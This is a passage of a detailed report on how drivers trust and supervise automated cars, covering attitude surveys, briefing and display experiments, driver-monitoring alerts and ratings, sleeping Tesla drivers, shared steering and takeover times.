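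Reliance affects safety most clearly, but trust is only one of its causes. In the 2025 experiment with students, higher reported trust correlated with a better score on a tablet task during automated driving, at 0.43. But the students were told to score as highly as they could, and that instruction alone would have drawn their eyes to the tablet. The evidence is also weaker than the reported p value of less than 0.001 suggests. A correlation of that size among 26 independent people would give a p value of about 0.03, so the analysis appears to have treated repeated measurements as if they came from different people.

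Drivers' reported trust does not always match their behaviour. Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, put 25 drivers through eight near misses in a simulator, at either Level 2 or Level 3. Drivers rated their trust before and after the scenarios, and the researchers coded where their hands were around the time of a collision alert. Judged by their hand positions, drivers progressively lost trust as they approached and passed the point of the expected collision. This behaviour diverged from the ratings, and the researchers concluded that ratings can miss parts of trust that behaviour reveals. However, hand position may be a poor measure of trust, because a collision alert may make people reach for the wheel whatever they think of the car. Holding the wheel also does not prove that a driver is cautious, since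 several people in the Volvo experiments were holding it and still crashed.

None of these measures can show by itself whether trust is accurate, because that also requires measuring what the car can do. Researchers can set the failure rate in a simulator, but *Trust in automated vehicles* reports an average session of about two hours per person. Two hours is long enough to study trust in a system that fails every few minutes but far too short for one that fails every few years.

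### Riders, non-riders and the public

Most people form their opinion of driverless cars without having ridden in one. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May 2026. Only 5 per cent had used a driverless ride service, and most doubted that such services were safe.

In a survey by the consumer-research firm J.D. Power (2024), 76 per cent of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident about riding in a fully automated vehicle, compared with 20 per cent of people who had not. Part of that 56-point gap probably reflects who chooses to ride, because people who already trust the technology are more likely to book a robotaxi. Among non-riders who lived in cities with robotaxis, 34 per cent were confident, 14 points more than among non-riders overall. People rarely choose where to live because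 of robotaxis, so this smaller gap is probably a better guide to the effect of seeing the cars, although those cities also differ from the rest of the country in other ways.

Riding in an automated car does seem to increase trust somewhat. In J.D. Power's 2023 survey, 47 per cent of riders said they had gained trust during a ride. This trust may not be more accurate, because riders learn how smoothly the car drives but hardly anything about how often it crashes. By the rule of three, 20 five-mile rides without a failure, or 100 miles, rule out only failure rates above one in 33 miles.

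J.D. Power's index of the wider American public's confidence in self-driving cars was 39 out of 100 in 2026, the same as two years earlier, according to Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (2026). Over the same period, the share of people who could correctly define full automation rose from 43 to 58 per cent. Knowing what a driverless car is evidently doesn't make people want to ride in one, and there is no reason it should, because the definition contains no information about safety.

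Other surveys give different impressions of whether trust is rising. In 2025, 13 per cent of respondents told the motoring organisation AAA that they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9 per cent a year earlier (AAA Oregon/Idaho, *For many Americans, concept of self-driving is cause for concern*). *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, October 2026) also described growing openness. But *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that comfort with robotaxis and fully automated private cars declined over those six years, while comfort with automated trains rose.

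Some of this conflict may come from treating liking, trust and willingness to ride as one thing. *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026), by the polling firm YouGov, measured them separately. Americans' general impression of Waymo worsened in 2026, yet more of them would consider using it. A person may think less of the company after reading about its cars in closed motorway lanes, and still book a ride because it is cheap or a car is nearby.

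Attitudes also vary between countries. Britons were the most wary in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73 per cent uneasy about driverless cars. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners are also uncomfortable with them, but tend to believe they will one day be as safe as human-driven cars. Chinese consumers are among the most confident in the world about the safety of everyday travel, and Zhang (2026), in *Survey reveals smart mobility trust gap*, reports a concern that their expectations of intelligent vehicles could exceed what the technology can do.

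Attitudes to driver assistance and attitudes to robotaxis are moving in different directions. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues found that American drivers' preferences shifted towards Level 2 between 2019 and 2025, whatever level they had preferred at first. People may reasonably feel safer with a steering wheel in front of them, but a Level 2 driver who trusts the car too much may stop watching the road. Robotaxi passengers don't pose this risk because they don't have to supervise the car.

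## Can information and training correct a driver's trust?

Drivers learn very little about rare failures from ordinary driving, so they have to learn about them some other way. A carmaker can describe the system before the first trip, display what the car has detected, explain what the car is doing, or let people practise with failures. Any of these can change how much drivers trust a car. Making their trust more accurate is harder, and many studies don't measure whether accuracy improved.

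Suppose a car handles moving traffic well but stopped vehicles badly, and its driver at first trusts it equally with both.

| | Trust with moving traffic | Trust with stopped vehicles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| After message A | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| After message B | 75 | 30 | 52.5 |

Only message B prepares the driver for a stopped car, but message A would seem more successful in a study that collects one overall trust rating. To see the difference, researchers have to compare drivers' trust in situations that the car handles well with their trust in situations that it doesn't.

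### Before the first drive

In a Level 3 simulator experiment, 40 people received an introduction designed either to raise or to lower their trust, then spent 17 minutes on a motorway with another task to do. Those given the trust-raising introduction looked less at the road and more at the task. When an obstacle forced them to take over, they took 1.15 seconds longer on average than the other group, and six of them hit it, compared with none in the other group. If the groups were the same size, a difference in collisions that large would arise by chance about one time in 50.

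The experiment had no neutral introduction, so it cannot show whether the positive introduction did harm or the negative one helped. It also doesn't show that the warier drivers had accurate trust, since a person who keeps watching the road at Level 3 gives up much of the system's benefit. When taking over was optional, the trust-raising group reportedly had 3.65 to 5 times the odds of overruling the car. Greater reliance would predict the opposite, and the result may be a reporting error.

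A 2026 experiment at the Japan Automobile Research Institute used briefings closer to what a buyer might hear. Fifty-five drivers new to Level 2 each received one of three five-minute briefings. The basic one told them to monitor the road and take over after an alert. The second explained how the cameras work and why bad weather affects them, and the third emphasised the system's limits. After a short practice, the drivers supervised a simulated car for 15 minutes, until the vehicle ahead braked too hard for the system to handle and an alert sounded. The table shows average trust out of 100.

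| Briefing | Drivers | At first | After briefing | After practice | After main drive | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 68.5 | 68.0 | 2.7 s |
| How it works | 15 | 50.7 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 64.0 | 2.1 s |
| Limits | 20 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 70.3 | 71.8 | 2.8 s |

Across all three groups, trust rose by about 4 points after the briefing and 11 after the practice drive. The type of briefing made no significant difference to these increases, and the people who had heard most about the system's limits ended up with the highest average trust. The researchers concluded that trust came mainly from experience, which in this study was only a short trip on a straight road where nothing went wrong. Drivers whose trust grew more also tended to report more mind-wandering, although the correlation was weak (0.30).

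The briefings did affect behaviour. Drivers who had learned how the system worked looked at its status display more than the other groups did. They also reacted to the alert faster than drivers who had learned about the system's limits, but not significantly faster than the basic group. Their annual mileage was only about half that of the others, and the reaction-time results list 21 people in the limits group, which had 20 members. Since every driver received an alert when they needed to act, the experiment provides no evidence about who would have noticed a failure without one.

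The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on whether an introduction can change trust. The most likely reason is that one used messages meant to raise trust in some people and lower it in others, while the Japanese briefings gave everyone the same core facts and varied the emphasis.

The second Ulm University experiment in *The More You Know* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2019) found that advance information can also keep trust steady after a malfunction. This would be dangerous if it led drivers to dismiss a fault that could kill them.

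### Names and advertising

Many buyers hear a system's name long before anyone explains it to them. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reported a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers about five Level 2 systems. Each person heard two randomly chosen names, without the brands, and said which behaviours would be safe, according to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get ‘Confused’ by Vehicle Automation Technology*. InsideEVs' *IIHS* reports that 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with 33 per cent for "ProPilot Assist" and 27 per cent for "Super Cruise".

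Those answers were backwards, since Cadillac designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving, while Tesla told Autopilot users to keep their hands on the wheel. But the survey can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of publicity, because many respondents must have known that Autopilot was Tesla's. Besides the name, owners have a manual, alerts and some experience to guide them.

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) had people learn about a car's system under one of two invented names, "AutonoDrive" or "DriveAssist", and then drive the real car. Global Fleet Management's *ADAS systems inflate automated driving capabilities to users AAA finds* reports that 42 per cent of the AutonoDrive group said afterwards that the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11 per cent of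 the DriveAssist group. The AutonoDrive group was also more likely to say that the system would make them more comfortable eating at the wheel (65 per cent compared with 27 per cent) or using a handheld phone (45 per cent compared with 13 per cent).

The name may not account for the whole difference, because the 90 participants also received different briefings, according to New Jersey 101.5's *AAA study drivers too willing to abandon responsibility to technology*. The AutonoDrive briefing emphasised capabilities and convenience, while the DriveAssist briefing emphasised limits and the driver's responsibility. AAA (2020) accordingly blamed both branding and marketing. The gap is much larger than any in the Japanese experiment, perhaps because it is easier to change what people say about eating at the wheel than how their attention drifts during a drive.

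Governments have acted against misleading names and marketing for driver assistance. Since 2023, California has barred carmakers and dealers from describing partial automation in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. In December 2025, the state's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" was misleading. China's industry ministry told carmakers in April 2025 to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous" or "smart" driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates offences for marketing that could confuse drivers about whether a car can safely drive itself.

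Researchers could use Tesla's switch to the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe to test whether a new name changes driving, if they could compare how closely new owners watched the road before and after October 2026.

### Showing what the car has detected

Unlike a name or a manual, a display can give drivers current information about the road ahead. Some displays draw a box around each vehicle and pedestrian the sensors have detected, and others draw the path the car is about to take. A driver supervising the car could catch a silent failure by noticing that a pedestrian has no box or that the path runs through a pedestrian.

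Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator. A quarter saw boxes, a quarter the planned path, a quarter both, and the rest neither. Each drove a route with six silent failures, in which the displays revealed the car's mistake but no alarm sounded. After each failure, drivers rated their trust and awareness of the situation.

Drivers rated their trust after events in which the car had failed to deal with a hazard. Those who saw the planned path rated their trust about 16 points higher than those with no display, and those who saw both the path and the boxes rated it 21 points higher. The average across all drivers was 46, on a scale where the highest rating was 91. Boxes alone did not significantly raise trust, but drivers who saw them reported more awareness. Drivers took over in time in 186 of the 218 events analysed, and the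 type of display made no significant difference to whether they did.

Trust rose while the car was failing, and drivers did not clearly get better at catching the failures, which is close to what critics of transparent cars worry about. A car that lets its driver see its mistakes does deserve more trust than one that makes the same mistakes invisibly, but only if the driver uses that information.

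Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly by raising drivers' awareness, which was associated with more successful takeovers. In their statistical model, the planned path had an indirect effect on success of +0.33 and a direct effect of −0.34. These nearly cancel, though the direct effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The boxes had a larger indirect effect, +0.43, and almost no direct effect. However, drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had caught the failure. Catching it may have raised their rating, rather than awareness helping them catch it. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

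Six failures in one drive made the task easier than it would be on a real road. An owner might see every pedestrian correctly boxed for months, and a missing box would then be the kind of rare target that people overlook.

*With a Little Help From My Car* (2026), a study of complex city driving, is more encouraging. It found that when the car shared its view of the scene, drivers switched the automation off less often but responded just as quickly when they had to take over. If they gave up only needless interventions, their trust had become more accurate. But a count of disengagements does not show whether, for example, a driver has stopped braking for cyclists the car has detected, which reflects better calibration, or for cyclists it has missed, which is more dangerous. The unchanged response time is some evidence that drivers had not simply stopped paying attention.

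The evidence for such displays is often weak. *The Effect of Augmented Reality Cues on Glance Behavior and Driver-Initiated Takeover* describes highlighting pedestrians and vehicles as promising for trust and awareness, but the experiment had only eight participants. Most studies of takeover interfaces in general report benefits, some find none, and a few find harm, possibly because drivers have too much to look at.

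### Showing how sure the car is

Wang and colleagues left numerical confidence scores off their displays to avoid overloading drivers. Other researchers have tested a simpler display, with a single indicator of how well the car can drive itself. In 2013 Tove Helldin and colleagues had 59 Swedish drivers supervise a simulated car in snow, and showed some of them such an indicator continuously. Those drivers trusted the car less and spent more time looking away from the road, but took over faster when they needed to. They could apparently use the display to decide when it was safe to look away.

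Alexander Kunze and colleagues reported in 2019 that drivers changed where they looked according to the level of uncertainty shown on a display. This is better evidence of calibrated trust than a change in average trust, because the drivers' behaviour followed changes in the car's ability. The display also increased their workload.

These displays are only as reliable as the software's estimate of its own uncertainty. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford detected the stopped Elantra as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, so a display of confidence in detected objects would have shown nothing useful until then. A plain message that the cruise control ignores most stationary vehicles at high speed could have appeared much earlier.

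### Explaining what the car does

An explanation tells the driver why the car is doing something, for example that it is slowing because someone is about to cross. In the thesis *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, Kim (2024) found in simulator experiments at Levels 2 and 3 that information about the car's manoeuvres increased trust and acceptance, especially when drivers heard it. Kim recognises that trust should match what the car can do. But an increase in trust doesn't show that drivers judge the car more accurately, since a carmaker could also increase trust by making a poor system sound competent.

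Explanations can also be wrong. Kaufman (2025), in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, compared people's reactions to identical driving with correct and incorrect explanations. When the explanations were wrong, their ratings of how much they would rely on the car fell from 3.65 to 1.60.

That drop in trust was a mistake if judged by the driving alone. But a car that describes a cyclist as a parked van may have misidentified the cyclist, even if it steered round safely this time. If it did, passengers would be right to trust it less. If separate software produces the explanations, though, an error in them may reveal little about the driving.

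Kaufman's result also makes the worry about persuasive explanations more plausible. If a bad explanation can lower trust in good driving, a fluent one could presumably raise trust in bad driving. A direct test would pair convincing explanations with unsafe driving and check whether people still intervened.

### Practising with failures

Drivers may take an automated system's limits more seriously once they have experienced them. In 2008 J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this with 24 people who used a computer aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process plant. People who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. A change in checking matters more for safety than a change in a trust rating. However, the participants were not driving, and they did not go months between failures, as drivers might.

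Drivers may learn little about one kind of failure from experiencing another. Some drivers in the Volvo experiments hit the object even though their car had drifted out of its lane 15 minutes earlier. A lane drift shows that the steering can go wrong, but a driver may reasonably not take it as a warning about braking. Practice probably has to include the specific failures that drivers need to catch.

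The lesson from a staged failure in training may also wear off. In Guo and Yang's formula, with the same illustrative weights as before, a driver who experiences one such failure would have a trust level of 0.82 after 100 successes, compared with 0.98 without the failure. After 1,000 successes, the driver's trust would reach 0.98 despite the failure. The formula assumes people never forget a failure, so in practice the effect could fade sooner.

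Most drivers get no practice of this kind. They learn about Level 2 systems by trial and error or from brochures and manuals, and only a minority receive any instruction from a dealer. A researcher quoted in Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* considers it unrealistic to expect training when people buy a car, and would rather improve the design. A carmaker could still require a five-minute lesson on the car's screen before the system will switch on. But staging a silent failure on a public road would be reckless, so drivers can practise handling the most dangerous failures only in a simulator or on a test track, which few car buyers will visit.

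## Do driver-monitoring cameras and alerts keep people attentive?

Few drivers get useful training before they use a Level 2 system, so carmakers rely on the car to detect when the driver stops supervising. A driver-monitoring system does this with sensors, a timer and alerts. Alerts change what drivers do, often within a week or two, but drivers also learn how to keep the sensors from triggering an alert.

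### From a glance to an alert

A driver-monitoring system first has to sense what the driver is doing. A torque sensor detects turning force on the steering wheel, so it can miss a hand that rests there without moving. A capacitive sensor detects touch. Cameras, often near-infrared, track which way the driver's head faces, and some also track the eyes.

Software then assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, a mirror, the centre screen or the lap. Every later step depends on this classification, which Ford's system probably got wrong in the Philadelphia crash.

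A timer starts when the driver's eyes leave the road or their hands leave the wheel. When it reaches a limit, the car gives a first alert, often an icon. If the driver doesn't respond, the car adds sounds, vibration or a pulse of the brakes. As a last resort, it may slow down or stop, call for help, and block the driver from switching the system back on for the rest of the trip (a lockout).

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, describe the sequence of alerts in a 2020 Tesla Model 3, whose Autopilot monitored drivers only through torque on the steering wheel. First, a small picture of hands on a wheel appeared on the centre screen with a flashing blue light, for up to about 15 seconds. One tone followed, then two, then a continuous tone as the car slowed and locked the driver out of Autopilot. The car sometimes skipped stages.

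### Does a quick look at the road reset the timer?

Suppose a driver looks at a phone for 20 of 30 seconds, in five four-second glances. One car's timer counts the seconds spent looking away, resets to zero whenever the driver looks at the road, and triggers an alert at 5 seconds. Another car's timer gains a second for each second the driver looks away, loses a second for each second the driver looks at the road, and triggers an alert at 10. The table shows both timers at the end of each glance if the driver ignores any alert.

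| Time | Driver looks at | Resetting timer | Accumulating timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 s | Phone | 4 | 4 |
| 4–5 s | Road | 0 | 3 |
| 5–9 s | Phone | 4 | 7 |
| 9–10 s | Road | 0 | 6 |
| 10–14 s | Phone | 4 | 10 (alert) |
| 14–15 s | Road | 0 | 9 |
| 15–19 s | Phone | 4 | 13 |
| 19–20 s | Road | 0 | 12 |
| 20–24 s | Phone | 4 | 16 |
| 24–30 s | Road | 0 | 10 |

The resetting timer never produces an alert here, while the accumulating timer produces one after 14 seconds. But the accumulating timer would allow a single nine-second glance, which the resetting timer would interrupt at five seconds, so a car needs both.

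The designer also has to decide how fast the accumulating timer should fall. If it loses k seconds for each second the driver looks at the road, a driver who keeps each glance away short can look away for a share k/(1 + k) of the time without triggering an alert. With k = 1, as in the table, that is half the time. With k = ¼, it is a fifth, which is closer to manual driving, where people look towards the road ahead about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. But a timer that falls slowly will produce more alerts for drivers checking a junction or reading a sign.

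### Wheel sensors and cameras

AAA's *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022) compares two cars that monitored the driver with a camera, a Cadillac Escalade and a Subaru Forester, with two that relied on the steering wheel, a Hyundai Santa Fe and a Tesla Model 3. Four researchers drove the cars on a California toll road at 63 mph with their hands off the wheel, pretending to be distracted while a colleague watched the traffic. The cars with cameras alerted the drivers about 50 seconds sooner on average, both when they lowered only their eyes and when they turned their heads towards the console. Darkness made no significant difference.

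AAA also found that the proportion of time drivers were engaged was about five times as high in the cars with cameras. Much of that difference comes from the test method, because the researchers looked at the road for about five seconds after each alert and then pretended to be distracted again. With this method, they would count as engaged 33 per cent of the time in a car that alerted them after every ten seconds of distraction, and 8 per cent of the time in one that waited a minute, however real drivers might behave.

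When the researchers tried to fool the systems, the two camera cars allowed more than two minutes of distraction in a ten-minute drive, compared with more than five minutes for the other two. Cameras are clearly better at detecting a driver who looks away with their hands off the wheel. How much better is uncertain, because the test covered only two cars of each kind and can't separate the effect of the sensor from the effect of each maker's choice of timer.

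### What drivers learn from alerts

Mueller and colleagues, from IIHS and MIT, lent the Model 3 to 14 people who had never used a Level 2 system. Over a month, these drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. The table shows the estimated rates.

| Week | Alerts that stopped at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles |
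|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

Drivers learned to respond before the car made a noise, and they also let the first-stage alert come on more often. They had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 per cent of alerts in the first week, but only 43 per cent by the fourth. After an alert ended, they took their hands off again about a second sooner. In the seconds around first-stage alerts, the share of time they spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 percentage points, as did the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving.

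Mueller and colleagues think drivers had found "windows of opportunity", periods in which they could do something else before the alerts became unpleasant. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, blames the system, arguing that drivers will learn to nudge the wheel if that counts as paying attention. The drivers ended two-thirds of the alerts this way, occasionally using a knee.

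The first alert could draw drivers' attention away from the road. The share of time they spent looking at the road fell from 77 per cent just before a first-stage alert to 56 per cent during it, because they turned to the centre screen where the message was. About half of these alerts came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

Autopilot lockouts seem to have worked as a deterrent, although the evidence is thin. Drivers were locked out nine times in the first week and once in the last, but a single driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts overall. One driver tried to switch Autopilot back on two seconds after a lockout.

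It is less clear whether people became more distracted overall. The researchers analysed behaviour only during alerts and for ten seconds before and after them, and for about a third of the first-stage alerts they could not tell where the driver was looking. They also measured the share of time spent looking away, not the length of each glance, so long glances may have become rarer even as short ones multiplied. Fewer long glances would be safer, because crash risk rises the longer a driver looks away. The Volvo test-track experiments, in which drivers with reminders watched the road more, also suggest that alerts can help. But IIHS points out that lapses can become so frequent that paying attention between them does little good.

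A camera would have removed some of these windows, because nudging the wheel would no longer count as paying attention, but it might create others. The San Antonio driver's brief looks at the road kept restarting his car's timer, though he may just have been glancing between the road and the map, as people do in any car.

### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

A camera can show that a driver's eyes point at a stopped lorry, but not that the driver has noticed it or intends to brake. Mueller and colleagues say that no system on the market can detect what a driver is thinking. Some drivers in the Volvo experiments were looking straight ahead when they hit the object, so no gaze timer would have alerted them.

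Researchers are trying to infer more about drivers from heart rate, breathing, pupil size and body movement. Jan Souman, a human factors scientist at the Dutch research organisation TNO, expects some uncertainty to remain whatever they measure. In TNO's *Safe co-drivership with AVs requires advanced Human-Vehicle Interaction and Driver Monitoring Systems* (2024), he notes that mistakes matter more as cars do more of the driving. A drowsiness detector that once gave tired drivers a helpful hint may now be used to judge whether a person is fit to take control.

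Stricter alert thresholds catch more inattentive drivers but also annoy attentive drivers, who may then switch the system off. Annoyance seems to be a smaller obstacle than carmakers might fear. In *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (2025), a survey of 3,475 owners, 87 per cent said they had the camera system on for most or all of their drives, although they thought some of its alerts were false. Most Level 2 users in IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* found attention reminders helpful, but a slim majority of those who had been locked out found the lockout irritating. These are owners' opinions and do not show that the alerts prevented crashes.

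### Rules and ratings

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets rules for Level 2 systems in Europe and other countries that apply it. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged and prompt a driver who looks away for more than five seconds. Separate European Union rules also cover manual driving. TNO reports that drowsiness warnings became mandatory in new cars in 2024, with distraction warnings to follow by 2026. Souman complains that such rules often lack specific requirements, so national authorities must interpret them when approving a car.

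Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, goes beyond what the law requires. As TNO described them, its plans for 2026 included rating cars on detecting drivers under the influence and people sitting in an unsafe posture. The plans left cognitive distraction, when a driver looks at the road without thinking about it, for a later year.

The United States has no federal requirement for driver monitoring in Level 2 cars. After the two Ford crashes, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to introduce one. It wants systems that warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, and that can distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it. It also wants alerts spaced to minimize the time drivers' eyes are off the road. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and it had already asked NHTSA in 2020 to require monitoring that met a performance standard.

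In the United States, pressure on carmakers comes partly from ratings. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) gives its top grade for attention reminders to cars that alert the driver in two ways, such as sound and vibration, within 10 seconds, and add a third kind of alert or start slowing down within 20 seconds. For the top grade in emergency procedures, a car must start slowing within 35 seconds, call for help and lock the driver out of the automation. Testers also try to defeat the monitoring by covering the camera, draping cheesecloth over the driver's face and strapping an ankle weight to the wheel.

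IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated one of 14 systems, Lexus's Teammate, acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Some systems came close on individual criteria. Nissan's hands-on system, for example, gave its first two kinds of alert after about 6 seconds and the third after about 21, a second too late for the top grade, according to InsuranceNewsNet. The ratings apply only to the versions tested, and Autobody News notes that the Tesla software was older than the company's December 2023 recall.

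A car could do well on these tests and still have the weakness that the San Antonio crash exposed. IIHS times alerts from the start of a single lapse and has no criterion for short glances that add up. It also runs its eye-tracking trials in daylight and without sunglasses, whereas both Ford crashes happened at night.

### The sleeping Tesla drivers

In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, asked the US Transportation Department what it was doing about people who sleep in moving Teslas. He cited an NBC News investigation that had found 43 videos of drivers who appeared asleep, 17 of them from 2026. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), he also asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked, or with drivers using hats and sunglasses to interfere with it. Some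 owners have posted videos suggesting they can do other tasks at the wheel.

Tesla did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the letter. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* quotes the company's general position that the systems "require active driver supervision and are not autonomous driving systems". Carscoops reports that current versions of Full Self-Driving are meant to detect an unresponsive driver and can stop the car.

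Tesla has made its alerts both stricter and more lenient. In 2023, it recalled about 2 million cars to make Autopilot drivers pay more attention. In August 2025, the company or its representatives said that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention" and that later software would have fewer "nags". NHTSA asked whether those statements were connected to a new feature. The agency was concerned that the feature recommended turning on the automation when the driver might be unable to supervise it.

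Fewer alerts may be fine. If half of Autopilot's first-stage alerts in the Model 3 trial came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel, a good camera could eliminate many of them without harm. Reducing the need for attention is harder to defend, because a Level 2 driver must still watch the road at all times.

The videos are poor evidence of how common sleeping at the wheel is. Nobody knows how many trips they represent, some people might be pretending, and in at least one case Carscoops could not tell whether Full Self-Driving or Autopilot was on. A short clip also can't show whether the car stopped a minute later. But any genuine video does show that the car was still moving with a sleeping driver when it was filmed, and at 70 mph a car travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds.

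The argument has spread beyond Congress. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) contrasts the questions raised in the United States with Europe's approval of Full Self-Driving, which relied on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed. In late November, *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) still reported dozens of cases across the United States and Canada.

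### Sharing the steering

Monitoring is meant to keep drivers attentive to a task the car is doing. An alternative is to leave the driver part of the task. With shared or cooperative steering, the car helps the driver stay in the lane, and this assistance stays on when the driver adjusts the wheel.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 regular users of Level 2 systems. Ford's and Nissan's systems keep steering when the driver makes a small correction, while Tesla's and General Motors' stop. Each of these two groups included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel. The owners watched videos of a car of their own make passing a pickup and trailer. Ford and Nissan owners were less likely than Tesla and General Motors owners to say they would go on driving hands-free, by 40 per cent when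 the trailer was touching the lane line and by 48 per cent when it was weaving.

Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that drivers intervene less when they have to keep reactivating the system afterwards. That makes sense, but Ford buyers may differ from Tesla buyers, and what owners say they would do is only a rough guide to what they do when driving. Having a hand on the wheel did not prevent crashes in the Volvo experiments.

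Shared steering can also help drowsy drivers without first detecting that they are drowsy. In *Identifying Driver Drowsiness and Preventing Lane Departures under Partial Driving Automation*, Saito, Itoh and Inagaki describe a scheme in which drivers keep their hands on the wheel and the car applies partial steering when it predicts that their input will take it out of the lane. This is useful because, as they note, existing drowsiness detectors tend to be unreliable. It would not help a driver who stays in lane while approaching a stopped lorry.

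### Automation as backup

A more radical option is to reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the car takes over only when the person is distracted. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, with 91 students in a desktop simulator at Delft University of Technology. Some supervised a Level 2 system, some drove manually, and some drove with the automated backup. All did a memory task on a laptop beside them during a drive of under three minutes. A fallen tree and then a stalled motorcycle blocked the lane, and the automation was programmed not to detect either.

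Students who supervised the automation looked away about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those with a backup and 53 per cent for those driving manually. Ten of the 13 supervisors with their hands off the wheel did nothing about the tree, compared with two of the 13 who kept a hand on the wheel. Two in each group did nothing about the motorcycle. Keeping a hand on the wheel helped the first time, but the hands-off group may also have been unsure whether they were allowed to intervene.

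These results support keeping the person in charge, but the collisions are not evidence for this particular backup. One version took over whenever the driver looked away for too long. The other did so only if a collision or departure from the road was also predicted.

| How the student drove | Hazards met | Collisions | Time under automated control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manually | 24 | 0 | None |
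| Backup triggered by gaze alone | 52 | 12 | 56% |
| Backup triggered by gaze and a predicted conflict | 50 | 33 | 17% |

Cabrall and colleagues attribute 37 of the 45 collisions to artefacts of the experiment rather than complacency. The backup malfunctioned in 18 of them, and in the other 19, students were trying to avoid the hazard but could not get control back from the car. Those 19 look more like the main danger of the design than an artefact. Because of a programming error, a distracted student had to look at the road for four seconds, twice as long as intended, before the system counted them as attentive, but the motorcycle appeared about two seconds ahead.

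The paper concludes that the version that also checked for a conflict was better, because it took over less often and students liked it more. It also concludes that this version was no less safe, based on how long cars spent off the road, but students using it hit far more hazards. The paper reports that backup significantly reduced time off the road, from 7 per cent with manual driving to 4 per cent, although the p value of 0.068 is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

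The researchers also didn't tell some students about the backup, reasoning that people can't rely on something they don't know about. Hiding it made no measurable difference in these short drives. On the road, owners would soon notice their car slowing down by itself, and could reasonably object if nobody had told them why.

There is better evidence for the general idea from automatic emergency braking, a simpler backup. Nissan Rogues equipped with it had far fewer rear-end crashes than those without it. It keeps the person driving, but for that reason it can't replace a Level 2 system for people who want a rest from steering in traffic.

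## How quickly can a person take back control when asked?

At Level 3, a person may look away from the road until the car issues a takeover request. In simulators, people with only a few seconds to avoid an obstacle usually brake or steer within two or three seconds of the request. When nothing is urgent, some people take more than 20 seconds, and even quick responses can be clumsy. The car therefore has to allow for slow responses as well as typical ones, and it needs a safe way to stop if the person doesn't respond.

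### From the signal to steady driving

If a person is typing on a tablet when the car chimes for them to take over, they have to notice the sound, look up, put the tablet down, and move their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. They also have to work out why they need to drive, where the other vehicles are and whether the next lane is free. Then they brake or steer, and bring the car back to a steady speed and position. Some of these steps overlap, since a person can take in the scene while reaching for the wheel.

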